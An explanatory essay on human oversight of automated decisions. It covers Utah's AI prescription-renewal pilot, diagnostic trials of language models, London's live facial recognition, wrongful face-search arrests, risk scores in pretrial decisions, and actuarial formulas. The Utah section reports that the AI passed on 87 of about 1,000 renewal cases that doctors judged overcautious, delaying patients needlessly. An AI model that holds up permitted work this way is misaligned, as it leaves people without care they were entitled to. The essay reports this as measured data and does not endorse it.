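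| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal, and the reviewer agreed | 655 |
| AI proposed renewal, the reviewer wanted more information, and a second reviewer sided with the AI | 43 |
| AI proposed renewal, and both reviewers wanted more information | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

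The first reviewer accepted 91 percent of proposals, but that figure does not measure the AI's accuracy. Some of the other 9 percent may have been correct. For example, the reviewer might have wanted a recent blood test, which might then have shown that the drug was fine. Reviewers could also easily approve a renewal that a missing fact would have ruled out, because they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. They were also Doctronic's own doctors.

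The 97 percent figure needs even more caution because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If someone had also rechecked the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those too. In a fairer comparison, from slides by the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests much of the 9 percent reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

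About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with reviewers as minor to moderate at worst. This is mildly reassuring, although a patient harmed by a prescription renewal may not realise the renewal caused the harm or know where to report it. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

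Doctronic could adjust the AI to pass fewer cases to doctors. That would help some of the 87 patients per 1,000 whose renewals the AI delayed needlessly, but the AI would also renew prescriptions without a doctor's review for some of the 193 who needed one. The state's AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no rush to reduce it.

### The licensing board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this can spend months or years on an outdated treatment. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, and the board later ratified it unanimously,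 according to minutes from the State of Utah.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

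This reply deals well with the danger in phase one, but the board was mainly worried about later phases. Having doctors approve renewals in phase one does not make later renewals safe without that approval. However, the board compared the AI with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient at each renewal. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the software's questions may be more thorough than what many patients get now, even though it can't take their blood pressure or notice swollen ankles.

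The state made some concessions. It set up a joint working group with the board, tightened the requirements on medical records and, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), dropped two drugs from the list. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Headlines saying that AI was prescribing alone in Utah were therefore premature. The agreement lasts 12 months from 24 October 2025, and the state can extend it once, by up to a year.

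Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah has approved, including one for refills from August AI. In another, software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients. Doctors check the prescriptions for its first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards, and then at least 10 percent each month. Nolla met the licensing board before it started, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Acne cream is also a more sensible place to start than blood thinners, because the most likely result of a mistake is red or peeling skin.

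### Who pays for a bad renewal in Utah

A patient harmed by a Doctronic renewal can still sue the company, because the agreement leaves ordinary legal remedies in place. Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* rules out state responsibility for losses arising from such pilots, and Doctronic has agreed to cover any claims against the offices that supervise it. The company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

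The agreement gives doctors an unusual protection. Each renewal needs a named prescriber, and the state has promised not to discipline a doctor merely for allowing her name to be used on renewals the AI decided, provided she has no direct contact with the patient. This is sensible, since it would be unfair to take away her licence over a decision she never saw. But it also makes the name on the prescription rather misleading, because patients would assume that the named doctor had thought about their case.

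A patient could still find it hard to win a lawsuit. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, and the state has since had the terms changed to clarify liability. Even with clear terms, the patient might have to show that the AI fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor. She could lose if the renewal was one of the errors that remain even when the system works well. Digital Diagnostics' promise about its eye test is a better model because it covers wrong results without requiring proof of carelessness.

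### Language models and diagnosis

Diagnosis is an even broader task, and much of the recent evidence comes from language models working on written cases. In the trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone beat doctors with access to it by 16 percentage points. Later trials found a smaller gap. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 doctors on how they would manage five patients, including decisions such as whether to operate or wait. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference sources and took about two minutes longer per case. The trial detected no difference between GPT-4 alone and doctors with GPT-4, but it could not rule out a gap of several points either way.

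How doctors use a model seems to matter. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI assess cases independently, then gave the clinicians a summary of where the two assessments agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, against 75 percent with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, not significantly better than either AI-assisted group. This is one of the more encouraging results for human review, although the clinicians did no better than the AI alone.

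Averages can hide cases where a doctor does better than an AI. In a trial in Pakistan led by Ihsan Qazi, doctors who had trained in using AI scored about 71 percent with GPT-4o and 43 percent without it. The model alone had an even higher average score, but doctors using it did better than the model alone in roughly three cases out of ten, often where the patient's circumstances or a warning sign mattered.

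All these trials used written cases, and someone who writes a case has already done part of the diagnosis by deciding which facts to include. A real patient may mention the most important symptom late or not at all. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this problem by giving OpenAI's o1 model the actual records of fewer than 80 emergency patients. The model gave the right diagnosis, or something very close, for about two-thirds of them using the information available on arrival, while two experienced doctors each did so for about half. But the records still depended on what a nurse had noticed and chosen to write down.

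Models can perform much worse when they have to get their facts from untrained people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of an imaginary illness. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People who discussed the same illness with a model named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Some model users left out important details, and others ignored good suggestions. This is a bad sign for any service in which patients talk only to software, including prescription services, although questions about a single familiar drug are easier to answer than "what is wrong with me?"

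*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes in the background and interrupted only when it found a possible problem. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of visits and found that clinicians with the AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Their patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped to run the study. Because the model checked the clinicians' decisions, the arrangement did not rely on a person to watch for rare mistakes.

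The models in these trials are several generations old, and current models would probably do better on written cases. That makes the open questions about real patients more pressing. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform doctors who use it, but notes that many doctors in such studies had never used an advanced model before. It calls for studies in live clinics.

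### Whether a clinician in the loop protects patients

Regulators usually respond to this uncertainty by requiring a clinician to approve what the AI recommends. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that this moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In the paper's example, a doctor uses ultrasound to examine a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the lump turns out to be cancer, she may be sued for the delay.

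In a malpractice claim, the court compares the doctor with a reasonable colleague, so having followed an AI's advice is a weak defence, and overruling a correct warning can look very bad. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested this on mock jurors, who read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. With no AI involved, 56 percent sided with the patient. That rose to 73 percent when an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient, but the difference from 56 percent could be due to chance.

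These incentives could make the human check less useful. The thyroid doctor has examined the patient herself and has a good reason to override the AI, and corrections like this reduce errors. But agreeing with the AI is safer for her career, even if it is worse for the patient. The mock jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist when they were told how often the AI raised false alarms, so hospitals and developers could help by measuring and publishing that rate.

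Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, goes further and describes human oversight in healthcare as mostly symbolic. Abulibdeh argues that clinicians are short of time and tend to defer to the software, and that a single reviewer is unlikely to notice when it works badly for a particular group of patients. The last point seems right, since one doctor sees too few patients to detect such a pattern. But "symbolic" doesn't describe every case. Swedish radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and their reading was not a formality. The criticism fits best where a doctor has to approve a finished recommendation in a few seconds.

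Abulibdeh proposes treating the AI as one voice in a discussion among clinicians, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability to the organisations that design and deploy them. Moving liability is the most practical of these. A hospital chooses the software and decides how many cases each doctor must review, so it has far more control over the error rate than a busy doctor does. It can also buy insurance. Doctors would still answer for their own carelessness, such as approving renewals without opening them. For now, though, American states are mostly keeping licensed humans accountable while letting AI support care and sometimes deliver it, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026).

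Medical bodies want to keep the clinician for other reasons. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote in a joint letter to the chair of Utah's licensing board that a refill request can be a chance to find out that a patient is getting worse or needs a follow-up visit. It opposes letting AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time, and does not accept agreement rates alone as proof of safety. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said AI tools that practise medicine on their own should have to meet very high standards, as humans do, and he doubts they can.

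The ACP is right about agreement rates, but its argument about missed opportunities depends on what doctors do with refill requests. If they read the record and ring patients who seem unwell, removing doctors from the process would lose something valuable. Very little would be lost if they approve a list between appointments, and patients who now run out of tablets while they wait would benefit. Doctors' organisations have an interest in keeping work for doctors, as Doctronic does in taking it over. Utah could settle much of this by randomly assigning willing patients to the AI or to their usual clinic, then comparing missed doses, overdue blood tests and hospital admissions. Serious harm from a renewal is probably rare, so the trial would need many more than the 1,250 patients whose renewals the state planned to review in full.

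## Policing: face matching and risk scores

Unlike the patients in Utah's pilot, people the police scan in the street have usually not agreed to it. But police forces and courts seldom let software act alone. The software picks out a face or scores a defendant, and an officer or judge decides what to do.

### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs of people the police want to find. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses it.

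1. Officers put together a *watchlist* of photographs. It can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders and missing people. Software turns each face into a set of numbers.
2. The software does the same with the face of everyone who walks past, and scores its similarity to the faces on the list.
3. If a score exceeds a set threshold, the software alerts the officers. Otherwise it deletes the person's facial data immediately and blurs the face on the officers' screen.
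4. A trained officer compares the two pictures and decides whether the match is plausible.
5. Officers may then stop the person and ask questions. The Met's policy says that an alert is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, a search or detention.

A human is involved in every decision to arrest, but the software alone makes the far more common decision to let somebody walk on. Nobody can check that decision because of the blurring, so officers can correct a false alarm but not a miss.

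The threshold determines how many false alarms and missed matches there are. Suppose three people walk past the camera. A wanted burglar looks straight at it and scores 0.70. A wanted robber in a cap scores 0.61, and an innocent man who resembles somebody on the list scores 0.62. With a threshold of 0.60, the software flags all three, so it catches both criminals but raises a false alarm. At 0.64, it flags only the burglar and misses the robber. No threshold can catch both criminals without also flagging the innocent man, because he scores higher than the robber.

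The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.60 from January 2020 to June 2024 and has used 0.64 since late July 2024. A longer watchlist also raises the chance of a false match, because the software compares each face with more photographs. In a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, the software falsely matched about one face in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 people, but one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. Most of the watchlists in the Met's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), contain between 17,000 and 19,000 people.

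### What the London figures show

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, more than three million faces passed the Met's cameras in 2025, and the software raised 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is about one false alert for every 250,000 faces. If the software had been right about 99.9 percent of the faces, it would have raised about 3,000 false alerts.

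The two figures cover different periods. Holgate and Farbey report 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, while Clarke, in *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports that a barrister opposing the Met put the total for the full year at around four million faces. No plausible correction for this mismatch would bring the rate close to one in 1,000.

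False alerts fell from 87.5 percent of all the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, according to South East Londoner. Between January and early September 2024, when the threshold was 0.60 most of the time, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The higher threshold probably explains a good part of the improvement since then.

*LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts from 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. Ten of the alerts, or about 0.5 percent, were false. In the earlier example of rare targets, 91 percent of alerts were false because the false-alarm rate was much higher.

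The count of false alerts depends on officers identifying the person flagged. The Met's log for 2026 shows 13 confirmed false alerts up to 7 September, and about 38 more alerts that the force classes as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were false, the total would be only about 50.

A true alert also doesn't mean there was reason to arrest the person. Some people are on the list only because they are under a court order, and they may be obeying it. The 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests. In Wood Green on 18 March 2026, the cameras scanned an estimated 31,360 faces and raised 22 alerts, two of them false. Police arrested ten people and took no action over 11 alerts.

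### Who gets the false alerts

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

A sample of ten cases is small but can still be informative. At the 2021 census about 13.5 percent of Londoners were Black, though the share among passers-by was probably higher at some of the Met's camera sites. If 40 percent of all passers-by were Black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more of the ten people falsely flagged would be Black only about 1.2 percent of the time. The share would have to be nearly half for that chance to reach 5 percent. The small sample is therefore not enough to justify the Met's claim.

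The cause may be the watchlist rather than the software. A false match needs two similar faces, so if Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, Black passers-by will get more false alerts even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, notes that the NPL found no significant variation by race, age or gender at thresholds of 0.6 or above. But an innocent man has much the same complaint whether the police stop him because of bad software or because of who else is on the list.

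### Misses, and a trial that caught nobody

Much less is known about misses. The Met's log doesn't record them, and hardly could, since nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The best evidence comes from tests that put people with known identities in front of the cameras. The NPL ran such a test for *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) and found that, at a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised about 89 percent of the people it should have. ID Tech Wire reports that the rate was lower for Black women, though the difference was not statistically significant.

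If the 89 percent rate also held in the street, the 2,067 true alerts would mean that about 250 people on the watchlist had walked past unnoticed. The real number is probably higher, because the Met now uses a stricter threshold, and people who know the police want them can look down or cross the road.

A low false-alert rate also does not justify scanning large numbers of people if the system finds nobody. The British Transport Police, who police the railways, spent £320,000 on a trial in London that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that no arrests came directly from the system. At the Met's rate, that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests, though the comparison is rough because the watchlists and locations were different.

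### Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, was going home from a shift with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime. Near London Bridge station, the Met's cameras wrongly matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after he was accused of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

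According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list but questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group that supported his case, says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, during which he showed several identity documents and officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. Thompson said his bank cards and passport "weren't enough to convince the police". The judgment says officers were able to confirm his identity from a photograph of his passport on his phone, and let him go after looking at police records about his brother. Both accounts could be true if officers accepted the passport only after checking those records.

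Thompson sued, and the Met paid him a settlement under an agreement reached in December 2024. By then the Met had replaced its old policy, so he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the new one. They argued that it left officers too free to choose where to scan people, which would breach their rights to privacy, free expression and assembly.

The High Court rejected this on 21 April 2026. Under the new policy, the Met may use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect certain events and infrastructure, or where it has specific intelligence that a wanted person will be there. The policy limits who can go on a watchlist, and a senior officer must be satisfied that each deployment is proportionate. The judges thought these limits were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

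The court judged a policy that did not yet exist when the police stopped Thompson, so the ruling does not show that they treated him properly. The claimants did not argue that scanning so many people was disproportionate, and the judges found they had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer, made a similar point in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026), though he accepted that the judges' approach was defensible. Thompson and Carlo said they would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal.

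### What the officers' check achieved

The software wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, of whom officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). So comparing the pictures prevented four wrongful stops, and talking to people may have prevented some wrongful arrests. Having information that the software lacked probably helped officers a lot, since a person in front of them can give a name, show a passport and be looked up in police records.

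Thompson's case shows how this can fail. Once the software had flagged him, he had to prove that he was not the wanted man, and his documents did not settle this quickly. The officers had reason to be careful, because a wanted man might carry false papers. But they already doubted the match, and the threat of arrest pressured him to hand over his fingerprints even though the mistake was the Met's.

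Officers checked 2,067 true alerts as well as the ten false ones, and the Met's figures do not show how many of the true ones, if any, they wrongly dismissed. By the override test, comparing the pictures reduced the total number of errors only if officers wrongly dismissed fewer than four. Many people would accept missing more suspects than that to avoid stopping an innocent person. Blackstone's ratio, applied in full, would allow up to 40, but he was writing about punishment, and a five-minute conversation is a much smaller harm.

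The outcomes of these arrests are also hard to assess. Clarke reports that, in reply to freedom of information requests, the Met said it could not readily track whether arrests after a face match led to charges or convictions. It also had no system for identifying complaints about facial recognition, which will make it hard to learn from the next case like Thompson's. The Met has collected some outcomes, since it publishes a total of more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned since the start of 2024, out of more than 2,100 arrested.

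### Searches of stored photographs

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, by comparing a picture of the suspect with a database of photographs. This is riskier than live scanning because the picture often comes from a poor security camera, the database is very large, and the culprit may not be in it. The person the software picks out is also not there to tell the police they have made a mistake.

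British forces can search more than 19 million custody photographs. In the NPL's test of the Met's live system, a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many false matches. If that pattern continued, searching 19 million photographs with the same software and threshold would produce about one false match for every three searches. Forces search custody photographs with different software, so this figure only illustrates the effect of database size.

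The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also tested that system. At one of the lower thresholds, the false-match rate was 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders had earlier raised the threshold to reduce this bias, but forces complained and got the change reversed. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56 to 14 percent. This is the same trade-off between false alarms and misses, but here most of the extra false alarms fell on people who were not white.

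The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that policing is confident its training and procedures protect the public from the bias, and that it has asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter. Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, plans to sue Thames Valley Police after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a burglar, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

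### Two wrongful arrests in America

Two American cases show how human checks can fail. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. An examiner at the Michigan State Police searched a database with a blurry image from the shop's camera, and the software returned a list of possible matches that included Robert Williams's expired driving licence. A Detroit detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out, although she had seen the thief only in the shop's security video. On this evidence the police obtained a warrant, and in January 2020 they arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* made the case public that June.

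At least four people could have stopped Williams's arrest: the examiner, the detective, the contractor and whoever approved the warrant. They all relied on the same blurry video, so their checks were not independent. Nobody found out where Williams was at the time of the theft. He later found a video he had posted that evening while driving home from work.

The second case had a real eyewitness, a woman in Manhattan who told the police in February 2025 that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. A face search of security footage produced several possible matches, including Trevis Williams. According to the police report, a match was not sufficient grounds for an arrest, so a detective showed the woman a set of photographs, and she identified him. The *New York Times* reported that August that she had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall. Trevis Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall,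 and his phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail after his arrest in April, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The woman's identification was weak evidence because it was not independent of the software's match. When software searches a very large database for the faces most like the culprit's, it tends to find people who look very much like him. A witness who then sees one of those faces among several ordinary ones will probably pick it, whether or not it is the right man. As with the EU's two-person rule, a second check adds little if the same likeness misleads both people.

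A useful check would use evidence other than the face, such as the suspect's height, phone records or fingerprints. Detroit adopted this approach in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and a set of new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone on the basis of a face search, or a face search followed by a photo line-up, without other evidence linking the person to the crime. New York's warning that a match was not enough for an arrest was weaker, because the detective could get around it with just a line-up.

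These cases cannot show how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, because that would require a count of all searches and their outcomes. But they suggest that matches from photographs call for more caution than live alerts. Shaun Thompson could show his passport within minutes, whereas Robert Williams could not dispute the false match until he was already under arrest.

### The Baltimore County gun alert

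Reviewers can also catch a mistake without preventing the harm. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, with an empty crisp packet. Omnilert software that scanned the school's camera feeds for weapons flagged the packet as a possible gun.

The school district's security staff looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who did not realise this, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They showed him the picture that had caused the alarm only after the search.

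Omnilert said that the system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to flag a possible threat for people to check quickly. This is true in a narrow sense, since the software is bound to raise some false alarms and the reviewers dealt with this one correctly. But the principal could still set off a police response after they had cancelled the alert, so the reviewers did not have the control over that response that everyone assumed they had.

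The school could have fixed this with a simple change, such as letting the principal see an alert only after the reviewers had confirmed it. That would add a delay, which could be fatal if the gun were real. If that delay was unacceptable, the school needed to ensure that a cancellation reached everyone who had received the alert, including any officers already on their way. Better gun detection would have made such incidents rarer, but the police could still have been left unaware that the reviewers had cancelled an alert.

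### Judges with and without risk scores

Courts also use software to help decide what to do with people before trial. In many American courts, a judge can either release a defendant on a written promise to return or demand cash bail, which keeps some people in jail because they can't pay. Several jurisdictions give judges a risk score to help them choose.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, current charge and previous convictions. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court and the risk of a new crime, and adds a warning if violence seems likely. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but showed them to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human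 Decision-Making* (2023) analysed 1,891 cases and found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. It also found hints that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a decision the judge didn't make. If the judge demands bail and the defendant stays out of trouble, he might have done so without it. Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found a way around part of this problem in a follow-up paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025).

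Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Because the groups are random, about the same number in each would behave well if released without bail, though nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 700 such people when she sees the scores and 690 when she doesn't, showing her the scores has spared about ten people an unnecessary demand for bail. The researchers can compare dangerous releases directly, by counting the people in each group who were released and then offended or missed court.

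By these measures, the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. To evaluate the algorithm alone, the researchers also had to consider defendants whom it would have released but the judge did not. How these defendants would have behaved if released is unknown, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. It generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge had the scores. It tended to recommend cash bail unnecessarily, and did so more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. A large language model tested on the same cases also did worse than the judge.

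This is a good result for human judgement, and unusually, it comes from a randomised trial. But the algorithm was quite simple, using only nine facts when a judge in court sees many more, and a more sophisticated one might do better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several hundred thousand cases from New York City and estimated that following its predictions could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42 percent without increasing crime.

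Those figures come from a simulation, which had to estimate how the people judges had jailed would have behaved if released. The Wisconsin study is a better test of what happens when a court uses a score, but it covered only one county. Neither study justifies a general claim that judges or algorithms are better. A court considering a risk score can copy the Wisconsin design, because it is inexpensive to hide the score in half the cases for a year or two and compare the outcomes.

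## Actuarial work and insurance decisions

Psychologists began comparing experts with formulas decades before courts gave judges risk scores, and insurers have relied on formulas for even longer. Insurance provides some of the best evidence for relying on calculations, but also a disturbing case where a calculation was trusted too much.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what will happen to someone. An expert can study the facts and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the facts into a formula based on earlier cases. About 20 studies had tested both methods on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. By Meehl's count, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic)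 and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed a much larger set of studies and found that the formula almost always did as well or better.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes a study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 judges to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a personality test. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others classified 70 percent of the 861 patients correctly. The judges averaged 62 percent, and the best of them reached 67 percent.

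*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were roughly tied, which still favours the formula if it costs less than the expert.

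Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. An underwriter, who decides what to charge an applicant, might quote £900 on Monday and £1,100 for an identical application on Thursday because she has just dealt with a bad claim. If the right price is £1,000, each quote is wrong by £100, even though their average is correct. A formula would at least give both applicants the same price.

The other main reason is that formulas weight the facts better. A formula's weights come from the outcomes of thousands of earlier cases, whereas a person has to guess how much each fact matters and can easily give a vivid one too much weight. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviews, even though the interviews gave them more information. Experts also get poor feedback. An underwriter who turns an applicant away never learns whether the applicant would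 have made a claim.

People are still needed to collect the facts. Somebody has to notice that a patient is confused before a formula can include that fact, and people seem to be much better at gathering information than at combining it.

### The broken-leg problem

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor has a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on any Friday. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should predict that he will stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

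Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who were free to depart from a formula saw too many "broken legs", or exceptions to it, and spoiled more of its predictions than they corrected. These experts therefore failed the override condition.

This can happen even when the expert has noticed something true. Suppose that 20 of the next 100 Fridays are wet, and the professor goes to the cinema on 14 of those and on 76 of the 80 dry ones. Rain makes him six times as likely to stay at home. But a friend who predicts on every wet Friday that he will stay at home will be right six times and wrong 14 times. She would do better to ignore the rain, because he usually goes even when it is wet.

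A broken leg is a good reason to override a formula because it is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Most facts, such as rain, only change the odds. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person should override the formula only when what she knows makes its answer more likely to be wrong than right.

### Errors that take decades to appear

Actuaries use formulas of this sort to price insurance. They also calculate *reserves*, the money an insurer must set aside for future claims, and advise on whether the insurer could still pay in a bad year. Unlike a doctor's mistake, an actuary's may take decades to appear, affects thousands of customers at once, and can often be traced to one written assumption.

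For example, an insurer sells each of 10,000 people aged 65 an annuity that pays £10,000 a year for life. Their risk of dying within a year is 1 percent at first and rises by a tenth with each year of age. Medicine and living conditions are improving, so the actuary assumes that death rates at every age will fall by 1 percent a year, but they actually fall by 2 percent a year.

| Annual payment | Customers the actuary expected to be alive | Customers actually alive | Total overspend so far |
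|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 8,775 | 8,827 | £1.6 million |
| 20th | 6,300 | 6,629 | £19.8 million |
| 30th | 2,840 | 3,575 | £76.4 million |

Before allowing for interest, the insurer pays out about 3.6 percent more over 30 years than it expected. This extra amount could be more than its whole profit. About three-quarters of it comes in the last ten years.

The insurer could not have spotted the error early from its own customers. After five years, about 12 more of them would be alive than the actuary expected, and chance alone often produces a larger difference. After ten years the gap would be about 68 people, just large enough to suggest that something is wrong. By then the insurer might have sold another ten years' worth of annuities at the same price. Selling to more people would not have helped, because that evens out luck without correcting a wrong assumption.

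Something similar happened to General Electric. In January 2018 the company said it would have to put about $15 billion into its insurance reserves over seven years, largely because of old long-term care policies. It had stopped taking on such policies in 2006.

### What an actuary's signature means

Because customers cannot check any of this, regulators want a named person to answer for it. In the United States, an insurer files a yearly opinion on its reserves, signed by an actuary appointed by its board. The actuary can say that the reserves are too low or qualify the opinion. The profession can discipline an actuary who signs carelessly. In Britain, a large insurer's chief actuary needs the regulator's approval to take the job and can be held personally accountable for failures in it.

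ASOP 56, the American actuarial standard on modelling, took effect in October 2020. An actuary who uses a model must check that it suits its intended purpose, understand its important weaknesses and take reasonable steps to limit the risk of relying on it. If other people built the model and she cannot fully understand how it works, she must disclose how far she relied on it. She should still try to get a basic understanding of its purpose, how it operates, what it is sensitive to, and its main strengths and limits.

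The British counterpart, the Financial Reporting Council's TAS 100, also requires models to be fit for purpose and subject to suitable testing and controls. In 2024 the American Academy of Actuaries stated in a paper on generative AI that the profession's existing code and standards apply to work done with it, so an actuary who uses a chatbot to estimate reserves is still responsible for the estimate.

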